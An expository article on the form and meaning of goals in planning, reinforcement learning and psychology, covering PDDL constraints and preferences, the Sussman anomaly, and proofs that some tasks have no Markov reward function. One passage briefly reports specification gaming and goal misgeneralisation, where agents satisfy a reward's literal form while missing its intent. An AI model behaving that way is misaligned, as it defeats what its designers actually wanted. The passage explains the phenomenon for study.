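# The syntax and semantics of goals in planning, learning and cognition

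## Goals as representations with a form and a meaning

A goal is a representation of an outcome that an agent is to bring about or avoid, and it guides what the agent does. In psychology, a goal is a mental state. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch et al., 2020) borrows a definition from the psychologists Elliot and Fryer, for whom a goal is "a cognitive representation of a future object" that an organism has committed itself to approach or avoid. In computer science, a goal is more often something that a person writes down for a machine. Planning programs take a logical condition on the final situation, many learning programs take a function that gives a number to each step, and agents built on language models take a sentence. The term "goal representation" covers all of these, since it refers to any item, internal or written,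 that directs behaviour once an agent combines it with knowledge of the world.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), David Abel, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, and Mark Ho, a psychologist at New York University, propose that researchers separate the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists and logicians do with expressions. Researchers can then ask whether two goals that are written differently have the same meaning, or whether there is some behaviour that a given way of writing goals cannot express.

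### Two properties of goals

Abel and Ho start from two properties of goals. Goals control rational behaviour, and they are compositional, meaning that they combine with one another and with knowledge. In a footnote, they claim only that these properties motivate most formal accounts, and deny that they are necessary and sufficient conditions for being a goal. A goal that its owner never acts on would therefore be an awkward case for their account but would not refute it.

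Goals control behaviour, as when a person who wants to run the Boston marathon draws up a training plan, does not skip practice and turns up at the starting line. A goal drives behaviour towards whatever makes success more likely, whereas a desire may not affect behaviour at all, and a habit may drive it without being rational.

A goal and a habit can look the same from the outside, though. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants the food and has learned that the lever produces it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. Psychologists tell the two apart with a procedure called outcome devaluation, or reward devaluation. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe an early version that Adams and Dickinson ran in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and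 received the other kind without having to press. The experimenters removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until the rats refused it. They then returned the lever but delivered no pellets. Rats that had learned to avoid the kind they had pressed for now pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the other kind.

Every rat had been ill and had gone off one food, so sickness itself cannot explain the difference. Because no pellets arrived during the test, the rats could not discover that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine an old belief (this lever yields sugar) with a new aversion (to sugar). Abel and Ho describe devaluation more loosely, as moving the water in a maze to a new place. That changes where the reward is, whereas the standard procedure changes only what the animal wants.

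The conditions under which animals pass this test are less settled than its logic. Earlier attempts with rats had all failed, but they had used schedules on which a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, whereas Adams and Dickinson gave each press a fixed chance of producing a pellet. Adams reported in 1982 that long training makes pressing insensitive to devaluation, in other words a habit, and several laboratories have replicated this. But Perez and Dickinson also list studies that did not find it, including two failed replications in humans and an experiment in which rats stayed sensitive through 20 sessions. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) still uses the procedure. Mice could fill up for 45 minutes on either the flavour they had worked for or a different one, and those with limited training pressed less after the flavour they had worked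 for. In a 1983 study, some rats pressed less after devaluation, but only down to the level of a group that showed no sensitivity at all. Perez and Dickinson infer that goal and habit add up within a single animal, so a lever press can have more than one source.

Goals can be composed with other goals and with knowledge. Combining "run the Boston marathon" with "avoid injury" produces a new goal, to run the marathon without getting injured. This goal still calls for practice runs, but ones that lengthen gradually. A runner who then learns that stretching prevents injury will add stretching to her routine without changing her goal.

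Combining the best behaviours for two goals does not always give the best behaviour for the combined goal. Abel and Ho show this with a drawing of a rat and some cheese. Goal A is for the rat to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, and goal B is for it to reach the same big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the best paths for the two goals takes the rat more or less straight to the big cheese, so it misses both small ones. The best path for the combined goal, which is to reach all three cheeses, collects them all. In symbols, with π* for the best behaviour under a goal and ⊕ for combination, π*<sub>A</sub> ⊕ π*<sub>B</sub> ≠ π*<sub>A⊕B</sub>. This counterexample rules out a general rule, but not special families of tasks in which the best behaviours do combine.

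### Syntax, semantics and compositional semantics

The terms "syntax" and "semantics" come from the study of language. The syntax of the sentence "Rex chased the neighbour's cat" is its form, which includes the words it contains and the rules that allow them in this order but rule out "chased Rex the neighbour's cat". Its semantics is its meaning. The sentence denotes a state of affairs in which a dog named Rex chased a particular cat. A compositional semantics derives this meaning from the meanings of "Rex", "chased" and "the neighbour's cat" and from how the syntax combines them. "The neighbour's cat was chased by Rex" has a different form but, for most purposes, the same meaning.

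Linguists value compositionality because it would explain how people understand sentences they have never met. It can also apply to representations without words, as long as they have parts and a structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) extends it to road signs. The red circle with a diagonal bar and the bent arrow on a no-left-turn sign each appear on other signs, where they contribute roughly the same meaning. A goal language in this sense is a set of basic goal expressions with rules for combining them. Its semantics assigns each expression a meaning, such as a set of acceptable behaviours or a ranking of behaviours from better to worse.

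### A robot, a parcel and five rooms

We can compare goal languages using a small example. A building has five rooms: dock, hall, stairs, lab and office. Doors join the dock to the hall, the hall to the stairs, the stairs to the office, the dock to the lab, and the lab to the office. A robot starts at the dock holding a parcel and must bring it to the office without entering the lab. The route through the lab takes two moves, and the route through the hall and stairs takes three.

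Most of the technical terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. As long as the robot keeps hold of the parcel, its state can be just the room it is in. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as going through a door or waiting. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete trip. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action for each state, including rooms the robot may never visit. The agent's *world model* represents which states exist and what its actions do. The robot's world model is a floor plan.

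*Reward* is a number attached to a step. A reward function is Markov if the number depends only on the latest step. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so that rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … add up to r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … The *value* of a policy from a given state is the average sum it earns when the agent starts there. A Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in this field, consists of states, actions, the effects of actions, a reward function and a discount factor.

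Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for entering the office, where the trip ends, and a penalty for entering the lab. With γ = 0.9, the values from the dock are as follows.

| Penalty for the lab | Through the lab | Through hall and stairs | Waiting at the dock | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | lab, hall, wait |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0 | lab, hall, wait |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0 | hall, lab, wait |
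| 1 | −0.10 | 0.81 | 0 | hall, wait, lab |

A value of 0.81 means nothing on its own. If all the rewards are doubled, every value doubles, but the robot has the same reasons to prefer one route to another. Abel and Ho conclude that rewards and values both belong to the syntax of goals. Rewards are the basic expressions, values combine them over time and over possible outcomes, and the meaning of both lies in a preference among policies.

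They are not quite consistent about which preference they mean. Mostly they mean a policy ordering, a ranking of all policies from better to worse. But when they discuss changes that leave the meaning of a reward function intact, they equate the meaning with the best behaviour alone. The last two rows of the table show why the difference matters, because the two reward functions have the same best policy but order the other policies differently. The hall route is best whether the penalty is 0.5 or 1. But if somebody blocks the stairs, a robot that maximises value carries the parcel through the lab under the smaller penalty and waits at the dock under the larger one.

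The obvious way to combine two goals written as rewards is to add them, but if a reward's meaning is the order in which it ranks policies, the meaning of the sum does not follow from the meanings of the parts. A lab penalty on its own ranks policies by how often and how soon they enter the lab, and the ranking is the same whether the penalty is 0.05 or 0.5, so the two penalties have the same meaning. Yet the robot goes through the lab when the smaller penalty is added to the delivery reward, and round by the hall when the larger one is added. Counting the sizes of the values as part of the meaning would fix this, but then doubling all the rewards would change what the goal means. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, point out that a theorist can make practically any semantics compositional by letting meanings be abstract enough, and they warn that this possibility alone does not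 justify doing so.

The cheese problem also arises here. The quickest way to the office leads through the lab, and waiting at the dock is one way to avoid the lab. Neither policy includes the route that satisfies both goals, so a robot that tossed a coin before each move to choose between the two policies would eventually walk into the lab.

Abel and Ho think that their framing must fit every account of goals, though they mostly assert this rather than argue for it. They also speculate that any account tied to experience will reduce to some kind of preference relation. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom they cite, denies that every pair of experiences can be compared. Preferences with such gaps are hard to represent as numerical values, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, whereas an ordering can leave two policies unranked.

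### Three things that "meaning" can refer to

If a designer writes the delivery reward but forgets the lab penalty, the lab route is best under the resulting goal. That route is part of the goal's *formal meaning*, which is what the expression picks out under the stated rules of its language. The *intended meaning* is what the designer wanted it to pick out, which is delivery by the hall. Neither meaning determines what a particular robot does, because the robot may have a poor floor plan, too little time to plan, or a policy left over from earlier training.

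Other writers have drawn similar distinctions. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who receives only the reward function she constructs. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish ideal, design and revealed specifications. In their example, the ideal specification is that a robot should move a mug within a certain time and break nothing. The design specification is a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The revealed specification is the behaviour that people observe once the system is running.

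Ordinary listeners correct for much of the difference between formal and intended meaning without noticing. Nefdt and Potts give the example "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam". The sentence could grammatically be about a bird, but listeners reject that reading because they know what birds can lift. This correction happens outside the compositional rules. *Compositionality in Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the meaning of a sentence in a strictly compositional language cannot depend directly on the speaker's intentions. A program that simply maximises the reward it receives does not correct for intended meaning as listeners do.

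Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term specification gaming for behaviour that fits a goal's formal meaning but not its intended one. Rudner and Toner give an animal example, a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler gave it fish for any rubbish it brought. The dolphin hid rubbish in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces, getting a fish for each. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, made the gap between the two meanings measurable in small artificial worlds. The agent learns from a reward, while a performance function hidden from it scores how well it does what the designers intended.

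An agent's behaviour can also depart from its goal's formal meaning when the goal is specified correctly. DeepMind (2022) describes agents that competently pursue a wrong goal despite being trained with a correct specification, and calls this goal misgeneralisation. Devaluation experiments are an older example. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models devaluation as a change in the reward for the food from 1 to −1. An agent that plans with a world model can use the new value at once. As Perez and Dickinson explain, an agent that stores only a running average of past reward for each action will keep pressing until it has experienced the bad outcome as a result of its own action. Until then, its behaviour does not reflect the reward function's new formal meaning.

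### What to ask of a goal language

Three questions apply to any way of writing goals: what it can express, when two expressions mean the same thing, and what it makes easy to compute or combine. Expressivity has limits even in familiar cases. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward function can capture certain sets of acceptable policies. Whether two expressions mean the same thing depends on the chosen semantics, as the two lab penalties show. Ease of computation also matters, and Markov rewards are popular in large part because they allow dynamic programming, a method that works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can come next. People face the same choice of form. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with the goal of cooking at home more. Both lead to nearly the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan from because it is simpler to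 think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

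## The goal condition in classical planning

In classical planning, a program receives a complete description of the starting situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Each action always has the same effects. The goal is a logical formula, and a plan succeeds if the formula is true when the plan ends.

### A planning problem and its goal

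The format goes back to STRIPS (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS describes the world as a set of logical statements. Each action has a precondition, which must be true before the robot can act, and two lists of effects. The add list contains statements that become true, and the delete list contains statements that may no longer be true. Everything else stays as it was, so the designer does not have to state that boxes stay put when the robot crosses the room.

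One of their goals is "push a box to place b", which they write as ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), meaning that some object u is a box and is at b. The formula does not include pushing, so if a box is already at b, the formula is true before the robot moves and the empty plan achieves the goal.

In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues developed the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) as a common format for planning competitions. One PDDL file describes the actions, and another gives the initial state and the goal. In simplified notation, the delivery task looks like this:

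| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Initial state | at(robot, dock), at(parcel, dock), and door(x, y) for every two rooms that a door joins |
| Action carry(x, y) | Precondition: at(robot, x), at(parcel, x), door(x, y) |
| | Adds: at(robot, y), at(parcel, y) |
| | Deletes: at(robot, x), at(parcel, x) |
| Goal | at(parcel, office) |

### From a formula to a set of plans

Abel and Ho describe the goals of classical planning as predicates on states of affairs. The first part of a goal formula G's meaning is the set of states in which it is true. Together with the initial state and the action model, G also picks out the plans that the robot can carry out from the initial state and that end in one of these states. For at(parcel, office), these plans include the two-move route through the lab, the three-move route through the hall and stairs, and endless variations in which the robot wanders back and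 forth first. The formula does not rank these plans, so a planner that returns the shortest one uses a separate measure of quality.

Two formulas have the same meaning if they pick out the same states. Sometimes logic alone guarantees this, as with "neither in the lab nor in the hall" and "not in the lab, and not in the hall". In other cases it depends on the world model. The formula

¬at(parcel, dock) ∧ ¬at(parcel, hall) ∧ ¬at(parcel, stairs) ∧ ¬at(parcel, lab)

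means the same as at(parcel, office) as long as the parcel is always in exactly one of the five rooms. If the building gains a cupboard off the hall, a robot with the longer formula can leave the parcel in the cupboard.

The same formula can also yield different plans if the model changes. If the designer deletes the door between the dock and the lab from the model, the same final states still satisfy the goal, but every plan now goes through the hall and the shortest has three moves instead of two. Similarly, the runner who learned about stretching kept the same goal but had a different plan.

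Whether a plan is valid depends only on the model. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish an operator, which the program applies to its description while planning, from the routine that actually moves the robot. If someone has locked the lab door and the model does not include this, the lab plan is still valid but fails when the robot carries it out. STRIPS could also treat a goal as unachieved when it did follow from the description, because the theorem prover it used to test goals stopped after a fixed amount of effort.

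### The Sussman anomaly

The blocks world is a standard toy problem in which a robot moves one block at a time and can only move a block with nothing on top. In its best-known puzzle, blocks A and B are on the table and block C is on A. The goal is on(A, B) ∧ on(B, C), a tower with A at the top and C at the bottom. University of Illinois course notes credit the puzzle to Gerry Sussman (1975), whereas Schuurmans and Patrascu, in *Planning Algorithms*, credit Allen Brown.

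Suppose a planner deals with on(A, B) first. It moves C to the table and puts A onto B. To get B onto C it must clear B, so it moves A back to the table, which makes on(A, B) false again. It then puts B onto C and A onto B a second time, for a total of five moves.

Starting with on(B, C) is worse. Moving B onto C achieves it in one move but leaves A underneath both other blocks. The planner then moves B to the table, C to the table and A onto B, which leaves on(B, C) false. It has to take A off, put B onto C and put A back, for a total of seven moves. The shortest plan has three: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B.

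A state satisfies a conjunction exactly when it satisfies both conjuncts, and a plan achieves the conjunction exactly when it achieves both. PDDL goals combine better than rewards in this respect, because the rankings that two rewards produce separately do not determine the ranking that their sum produces. However, a good plan for each conjunct may not join into a plan for both. The shortest plan for on(A, B) is to move C to the table and then A onto B, and the shortest plan for on(B, C) is to move B onto C. Whichever plan the robot runs first leaves a block on top of one that the other plan has to move, so the robot cannot run one after the other. The three-move solution uses the same moves, but moves B onto C between the other two.

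The University of Edinburgh slides on the anomaly conclude that a planner cannot plan for each subgoal and "then slap the plans together", and add that STRIPS produced inefficient plans for this reason. Dyer, in *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, makes the stronger claim that a planner that does not interleave its steps cannot solve the puzzle. The two sources seem to differ on whether the planner may undo a subgoal it has already achieved. If it may, it finds the five-move plan; otherwise it gets stuck.

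Schuurmans and Patrascu show that the same tower can be easier to build from a different starting position. If all three blocks start on the table, the planner only has to put B onto C before putting A onto B. If A starts on B, one conjunct is already true, but the planner has to undo it. In the Sussman anomaly, the planner has to avoid a move that would immediately make a conjunct true.

The Sussman anomaly is awkward for one way of planning, but it is not computationally hard. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* proves that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard for blocks-world problems in general, so no known method solves all of them quickly. In the proof, this difficulty comes from another kind of conflict between goals, called a deadlock. The Sussman anomaly contains no deadlock, and a simple strategy finds the shortest plan for every problem without one, in time that grows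 at most with the cube of the problem's size.

### Why the delivery goal permits the lab

The formula at(parcel, office) permits the route through the lab, and a planner that looks for the shortest plan will choose it. Adding ¬at(robot, lab) to the goal does not exclude this route, because the robot has left the lab by the time the plan ends. No condition on the final state can distinguish the two routes, because they end in the same state.

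Abel and Ho's table of goal languages lists first-order formulas in PDDL as being as expressive as Markov reward. The delivery example suggests that they are less expressive. A Markov reward function can favour the hall route by penalising the step into the lab, but a condition on the final state cannot take that step into account.

The designer could get the right route by deleting the lab doors from the action model, but this would record a prohibition as a fact about the building. A planner that later used the same model to plan an evacuation would not find the way out through the lab.

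### Constraints on the whole trajectory

PDDL3, the version for the fifth International Planning Competition in 2006, added constraints on trajectories and goals that a plan may leave unachieved. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, changed the definition of a valid plan. In earlier versions, a plan that passes through the states S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ was valid if Sₙ satisfied the goal. In PDDL3, the whole sequence has to satisfy it. For any condition φ about a single state:

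- (always φ) is true if φ holds in every state from S₀ to Sₙ;
- (sometime φ) is true if φ holds in at least one of them;
- (at-most-once φ) is true if φ holds during no more than one unbroken stretch.

Other operators express deadlines and order, for example that a truck may visit one city only after it has visited another.

The robot must now achieve the old goal, at(parcel, office), while satisfying the constraint (always (not (at robot lab))). The hall route satisfies this constraint, but the lab route breaks it at its second state. Gerevini and Long also let the designer put such constraints alongside the action descriptions, to express safety conditions and operating rules that every plan must follow even though nothing physical enforces them. The designer can therefore ban the robot from the lab permanently without removing the doors from the model.

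A formula with no operator still refers to the final state, so that old goals keep their meaning. Standard temporal logic, from which the operators come, would interpret the same formula at the start of the trajectory. There, at(parcel, office) would be false for every plan, because the parcel starts at the dock. Operators can also be misleading. A formula saying that the robot may be in the lab at most once permits it to go in and stay for an hour, though whoever wrote it probably had a brief visit in mind.

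### Preferences and their penalties

A preference in PDDL3 is a condition that the user would like a plan to satisfy but that the plan may violate. Gerevini and Long define (preference φ), as part of the goal, to be true for every trajectory, so it never makes a plan invalid. Whether the trajectory satisfies φ matters only for the plan metric, a formula that gives each valid plan a number. In the metric, (is-violated name) counts how many preferences with that name the plan violates, and the user multiplies the count by a weight. A PDDL3 goal can therefore define a set of valid plans and also rank them.

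Suppose that the robot's metric, which the planner minimises, is the number of moves plus a penalty if the robot enters the lab.

| Goal | All routes open | Stairs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel at office | Lab route (2 against 3) | Lab route |
| Parcel at office; never in the lab, as a constraint | Hall route | No valid plan |
| Parcel at office; never in the lab, as a preference with penalty 0.5 | Lab route (2.5 against 3) | Lab route |
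| Parcel at office; never in the lab, as a preference with penalty 5 | Hall route (3 against 7) | Lab route |

A heavy preference and a constraint lead to the same behaviour when all routes are open, but they differ when the stairs are blocked. The lab is then the only way through, and no penalty, however large, keeps the robot out, because a penalty does not remove a plan from the valid set. In the reward version of the task, a large enough penalty made the robot wait at the dock. Here it cannot wait, because delivery is still compulsory. If the designer makes delivery a preference too, with a penalty of 10 for failing to deliver and 20 for entering the lab, waiting costs 10 and the lab route costs 22, so the robot waits.

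Formulas that are equivalent as constraints can differ as preferences. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, the user would like every tourist to visit Paris at some point. If five tourists never go there, a single preference covering all the tourists is violated once, whereas a separate preference for each tourist is violated five times. As constraints, both versions would accept the same plans.

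Choosing the weights is harder than writing the conditions. In another of their examples, a worker has to finish three jobs and would also like a coffee break, preferably when colleagues take theirs, and time to review a paper. Getting home at a reasonable time matters more than the review or a sociable break. The metric, where lower is better, adds 5 for each hour, 4 for missing the sociable break, 2 for having no break at all and 1 for leaving the paper unreviewed. A plan that takes eight hours and satisfies every preference scores 40, while one that takes four hours and satisfies none scores 27. Violating every preference adds 7, the same as 84 minutes of work, so dropping them all gives a better score whenever satisfying them would take longer than that. The worker's description ranks the concerns but does not specify how much time each is worth.

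Sometimes the user wants a preference to outrank a cost whatever the cost is. As Gerevini and Long point out, the weight then has to exceed the highest cost that any plan could incur, and the user may not be able to work that out. They suggest minimising

is-violated(C) + (1 − 1/total-time)

so that a violation adds 1, while the time term stays below 1 and only breaks ties. This works if every plan takes at least one unit of time. Suppose the lab route takes 24 minutes and the hall route takes 45. In minutes, the hall route scores 0.98 and the lab route 1.96, so the hall route wins, as intended. In hours, the scores are −0.33 and −0.50, and the lab route wins. Changing the unit has reversed the order of the plans.

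*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) describes a competition problem in which trucks buy and store goods. The penalties for missing goods are mostly higher than those for breaking rules about the journey. The exceptions are two rules that keep the stocks of certain goods in balance. Breaking either one has a penalty of 13, compared with at most 12 for missing goods. A scarcity of one product can therefore make it better to leave other products at the market.

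### The limits of a condition on final states

What a final-state condition can express depends on which facts the state includes. Suppose the designer adds a fact, been-in-lab, that becomes true when the robot enters the lab and that no action deletes. The two routes then end in different states, and only the hall route satisfies the goal at(parcel, office) ∧ ¬been-in-lab.

*Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (Baier and McIlraith, 2006) automates this. Its goals include delivering all priority packages before the regular mail and never letting a truck's tank fall below a quarter full. The program converts such a goal into an automaton that tracks how far the trajectory has satisfied the formula, and adds the automaton's states to the planning problem as new facts. The goal then becomes a condition on the final state alone, so ordinary planners can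 work on it. On 64 test problems, an ordinary planner solved 60 after the conversion. TLPLAN, an older planner that handles temporal goals directly, solved 35, even with extra hand-written search advice. Baier and McIlraith call the result unsurprising, because TLPLAN doesn't estimate its distance from the goal to guide its search. *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences* (Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith) does the same for preferences.

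The extra memory can be large. If the goal is to make n conditions true at some time, in any order, a single automaton needs 2ⁿ states, one for each combination of conditions that have already been true. If each condition instead has its own automaton, and all of them must finish, the total number of states grows only in proportion to n. The planner still has to find one plan that satisfies every condition, so interactions like those in the Sussman anomaly remain.

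No amount of memory helps with a task that has no final state. *Search control in planning for temporally extended goals* (Kabanza and Thiébaux, 2005) considers goals such as achieving a condition whenever some fact becomes true, which can require the agent to repeat a cycle. For example, a robot might have to deliver every parcel that ever arrives at the dock. Even a constraint on the whole trajectory can fail to express the intended task if the trajectory has to end. Suppose a robot at the dock must be in the hall next, and a robot in the hall must be at the dock next. If time is unlimited, a robot that starts at the dock can obey this rule by moving between the two rooms forever. In Baier and McIlraith's logic, where every plan is finite, the robot can obey it only by never being in either room, because the last state of a plan has no next state.

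## Which tasks a reward function can express

A reward function can penalise the step into the lab, which a condition on the final state cannot do. Many reinforcement learning researchers make the much stronger assumption that a suitable reward function exists for any goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Abel and colleagues examined a narrower version mathematically, asking whether every task a designer might have in mind has a Markov reward function in an environment with finitely many states and actions.

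### What Alice wants and what Bob receives

In one thought experiment, Alice designs a task and Bob must learn it from her reward function alone. "What is a task?" and "How can Alice convey it?" are separate questions here. If a task were defined as a reward function, a reward function could express every task, and there would be nothing to investigate.

Defining a task only by its best policy leaves out much of what Alice may care about. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid from a well-known AI textbook, with one goal cell and one cell on fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" specifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves its starting cell. They therefore use three richer definitions of a task. Two concern deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state.

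| Type of task | What Alice specifies | When a reward function realises the task |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies are good; all others are bad | All good policies have the same value from the starting state, and every bad policy has a lower one |
| Partial ordering of policies | For some pairs of policies, which is better or that they are equally good | The values from the starting state follow the same order |
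| Partial ordering of trajectories | The same for pairs of trajectories of a fixed length | The discounted sums of reward along the trajectories follow the same order |

For the parcel robot, Alice could accept every policy that takes the hall route, or she could rank the hall route above waiting and waiting above the lab route. An ordering of trajectories can include timing, for instance that the robot should reach the office within thirty steps or, failing that, the stairs within twenty. The orderings are partial because Alice may leave some pairs unranked. A reward function may put such a pair in either order, so Alice cannot tell Bob that two policies are incomparable by leaving them unranked.

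Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that the most informative test of what reward functions can express is whether they can express an ordering of policies. In a complex environment such as a robotics problem, training rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect policies that training does produce. A task that consists of one deterministic policy is trivial to express, because a reward of 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for any other action makes that policy optimal.

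### A task that no reward function expresses

The main counterexample of Abel and colleagues has only two states and two actions. To illustrate it, suppose a robot shuttles forever between two rooms joined by an east corridor and a west corridor. Alice wants it to inspect both corridors, so it should come back by the one it did not take on the way out. There are four deterministic policies, labeled by the corridor out and the corridor back: EE, EW, WE and WW. Alice accepts EW and WE.

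A Markov reward function attaches one number to each choice of corridor in each room. Write x for the reward on the way out and y for the reward on the way back. A policy then has the value

(x + γy) / (1 − γ²)

from the first room, because the robot earns x + γy on each round trip and each later trip counts γ² times as much as the one before. EW and WE together use each of the four rewards once, and so do EE and WW, which gives

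V(EW) + V(WE) = V(EE) + V(WW).

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right, so no reward function can separate them. If EW and WE are both optimal, EE and WW must also be optimal. The discounted sums of rewards along two-step trajectories satisfy the same equation, so reward functions also cannot express some orderings of policies and some orderings of trajectories.

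Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement for sets of policies, under which good policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every bad one. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except WW. If EE, EW and WE had equal values, the equation would give WW the same value, so no reward function meets the strict requirement. But a reward of 1 for the east corridor and 0 for the west meets the looser one. With γ = 0.9, the values are 10 for EE, 5.3 for EW, 4.7 for WE and 0 for WW. No reward function can express the task of inspecting both corridors under either requirement.

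Skalse and Abate explain why with a general proposition about sets of optimal policies. A set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward function if and only if it contains exactly the policies that always choose from each state's list of permitted actions. The best actions in a state depend on the reward the agent can get from there onwards, not on what it did earlier or which of several equally good actions it takes elsewhere. Conversely, a reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly the listed policies optimal. For the corridors, accepting EW and WE puts both east and west on each room's list, so EE and WW are permitted too.

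"Optimal" here has to mean optimal from every state, since a policy judged only from the start can do anything in states it never reaches. The proposition also covers policies that choose at random. For example, no Markov reward function makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would also be optimal.

### Always moving in the same direction

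For the same reason, a reward function cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Alice accepts four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. If all four are optimal, every direction is optimal in every cell. A policy that moves back and forth between two cells is then also optimal, although Alice does not accept it. In a plain-language account of their work, Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot that should circle a grid either clockwise or anticlockwise. The correct move depends on which way the robot was already going, which cannot be determined from its position.

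These tasks become expressible if the state contains more information. If the state of the shuttling robot includes the last corridor it used, Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever it switches. The fact been-in-lab served the same purpose for goal conditions in planning. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which looks for the axioms behind such cases, cites a general procedure for building larger states that resolves the corridor counterexample. Abel and colleagues deliberately hold the states fixed. They point out that a reward that depends on history raises the question of whether the states should change too, and that general history-dependent rewards are hard to learn because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

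Another of their counterexamples concerns a state the agent never reaches. Suppose Alice accepts only policies under which the parcel robot takes the hall route and would turn back to the dock if it were in the lab. A robot that takes the hall route never enters the lab, so its value from the dock is 0.81 whatever it would do there. No reward function can therefore make the acceptable policies better from the dock than hall-route policies that wouldn't turn back. This matters less than the corridor problem because the robot behaves identically either way unless someone puts it in the lab. Alice could also express the difference by comparing values from the lab instead of the dock.

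Given these two kinds of failure, changing the effects of the robot's actions would not make the corridor task expressible. If EW and WE both reach the second room, both actions have to be optimal in both rooms, so all four policies are optimal. If one of them never reaches the second room, changing its action in that room produces an unacceptable policy with the same value. Abel and colleagues conclude that the task stays inexpressible even if Alice can choose either the effects of actions or the discount factor along with the reward.

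### How general the theorem is

Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three types of task, there is an environment and a task of that type that no Markov reward function realises in that environment. In their 2026 paper, Abel and Ho informally restate the theorem as saying that, in every finite process, some set of acceptable policies has no Markov reward function. This is too strong, because in a process with a single state, a deterministic policy is a choice of one action, and Alice can express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest.

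The restatement holds when there are at least two states and at least two actions in each. Suppose Alice accepts only two policies, which differ in exactly two states. If a policy is not optimal from every state, the agent can change its action in some single state without lowering the policy's value from any state. But changing a single action in either acceptable policy makes it unacceptable, so its value from the start state must fall. Both acceptable policies must therefore be optimal from every state, and mixing their actions gives other optimal policies that Alice rejects. In 2021 Abel and colleagues wrote only that such cases "likely exist" for any sets of states and actions larger than one.

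### An algorithm that finds a reward function or rules one out

Given a finite environment and a task, Abel and colleagues can compute a suitable reward function or show that none exists. Their method relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. For each state s and action a, let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes a in s, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. The policy's value is the sum of R(s, a) × ρ(s, a) over all states and actions. On the hall route, for example, the weights are 1 for leaving the dock, 0.9 for leaving the hall and 0.81 for leaving the stairs, so a single reward of 1 for going from the stairs to the office gives a value of 0.81.

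Once the weights are known, the requirement that one policy has a higher value than another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. We can then search for rewards that satisfy all of these inequalities using linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a quantity under such constraints. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows.

1. It lists the "fringe", which consists of every bad policy that differs from some good policy in exactly one state.
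2. It computes the weights ρ for the good policies and the fringe.
3. It requires all good policies to have the same value and every fringe policy to have a value lower by at least ε.
4. It looks for the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, it returns these rewards. Otherwise it reports that no reward function exists.

With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but a single good policy has only eight others on its fringe. The algorithm can ignore the rest because an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing one action at a time without lowering the value. A path that starts from a good policy cannot enter the fringe, where values are lower, so it ends at an optimal policy that is also good. A path from a bad policy must therefore cross the fringe to reach that optimal policy. Since the value never falls along the path,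 the bad policy is no better than a policy on the fringe, and so is worse than every good policy.

For the corridor task, EE and WW make up the fringe. The value of each must be at least ε below the common value of EW and WE, so V(EE) + V(WW) must be at least 2ε below V(EW) + V(WE). But the two sums are equal, so ε cannot be positive, and the algorithm reports that no reward function exists.

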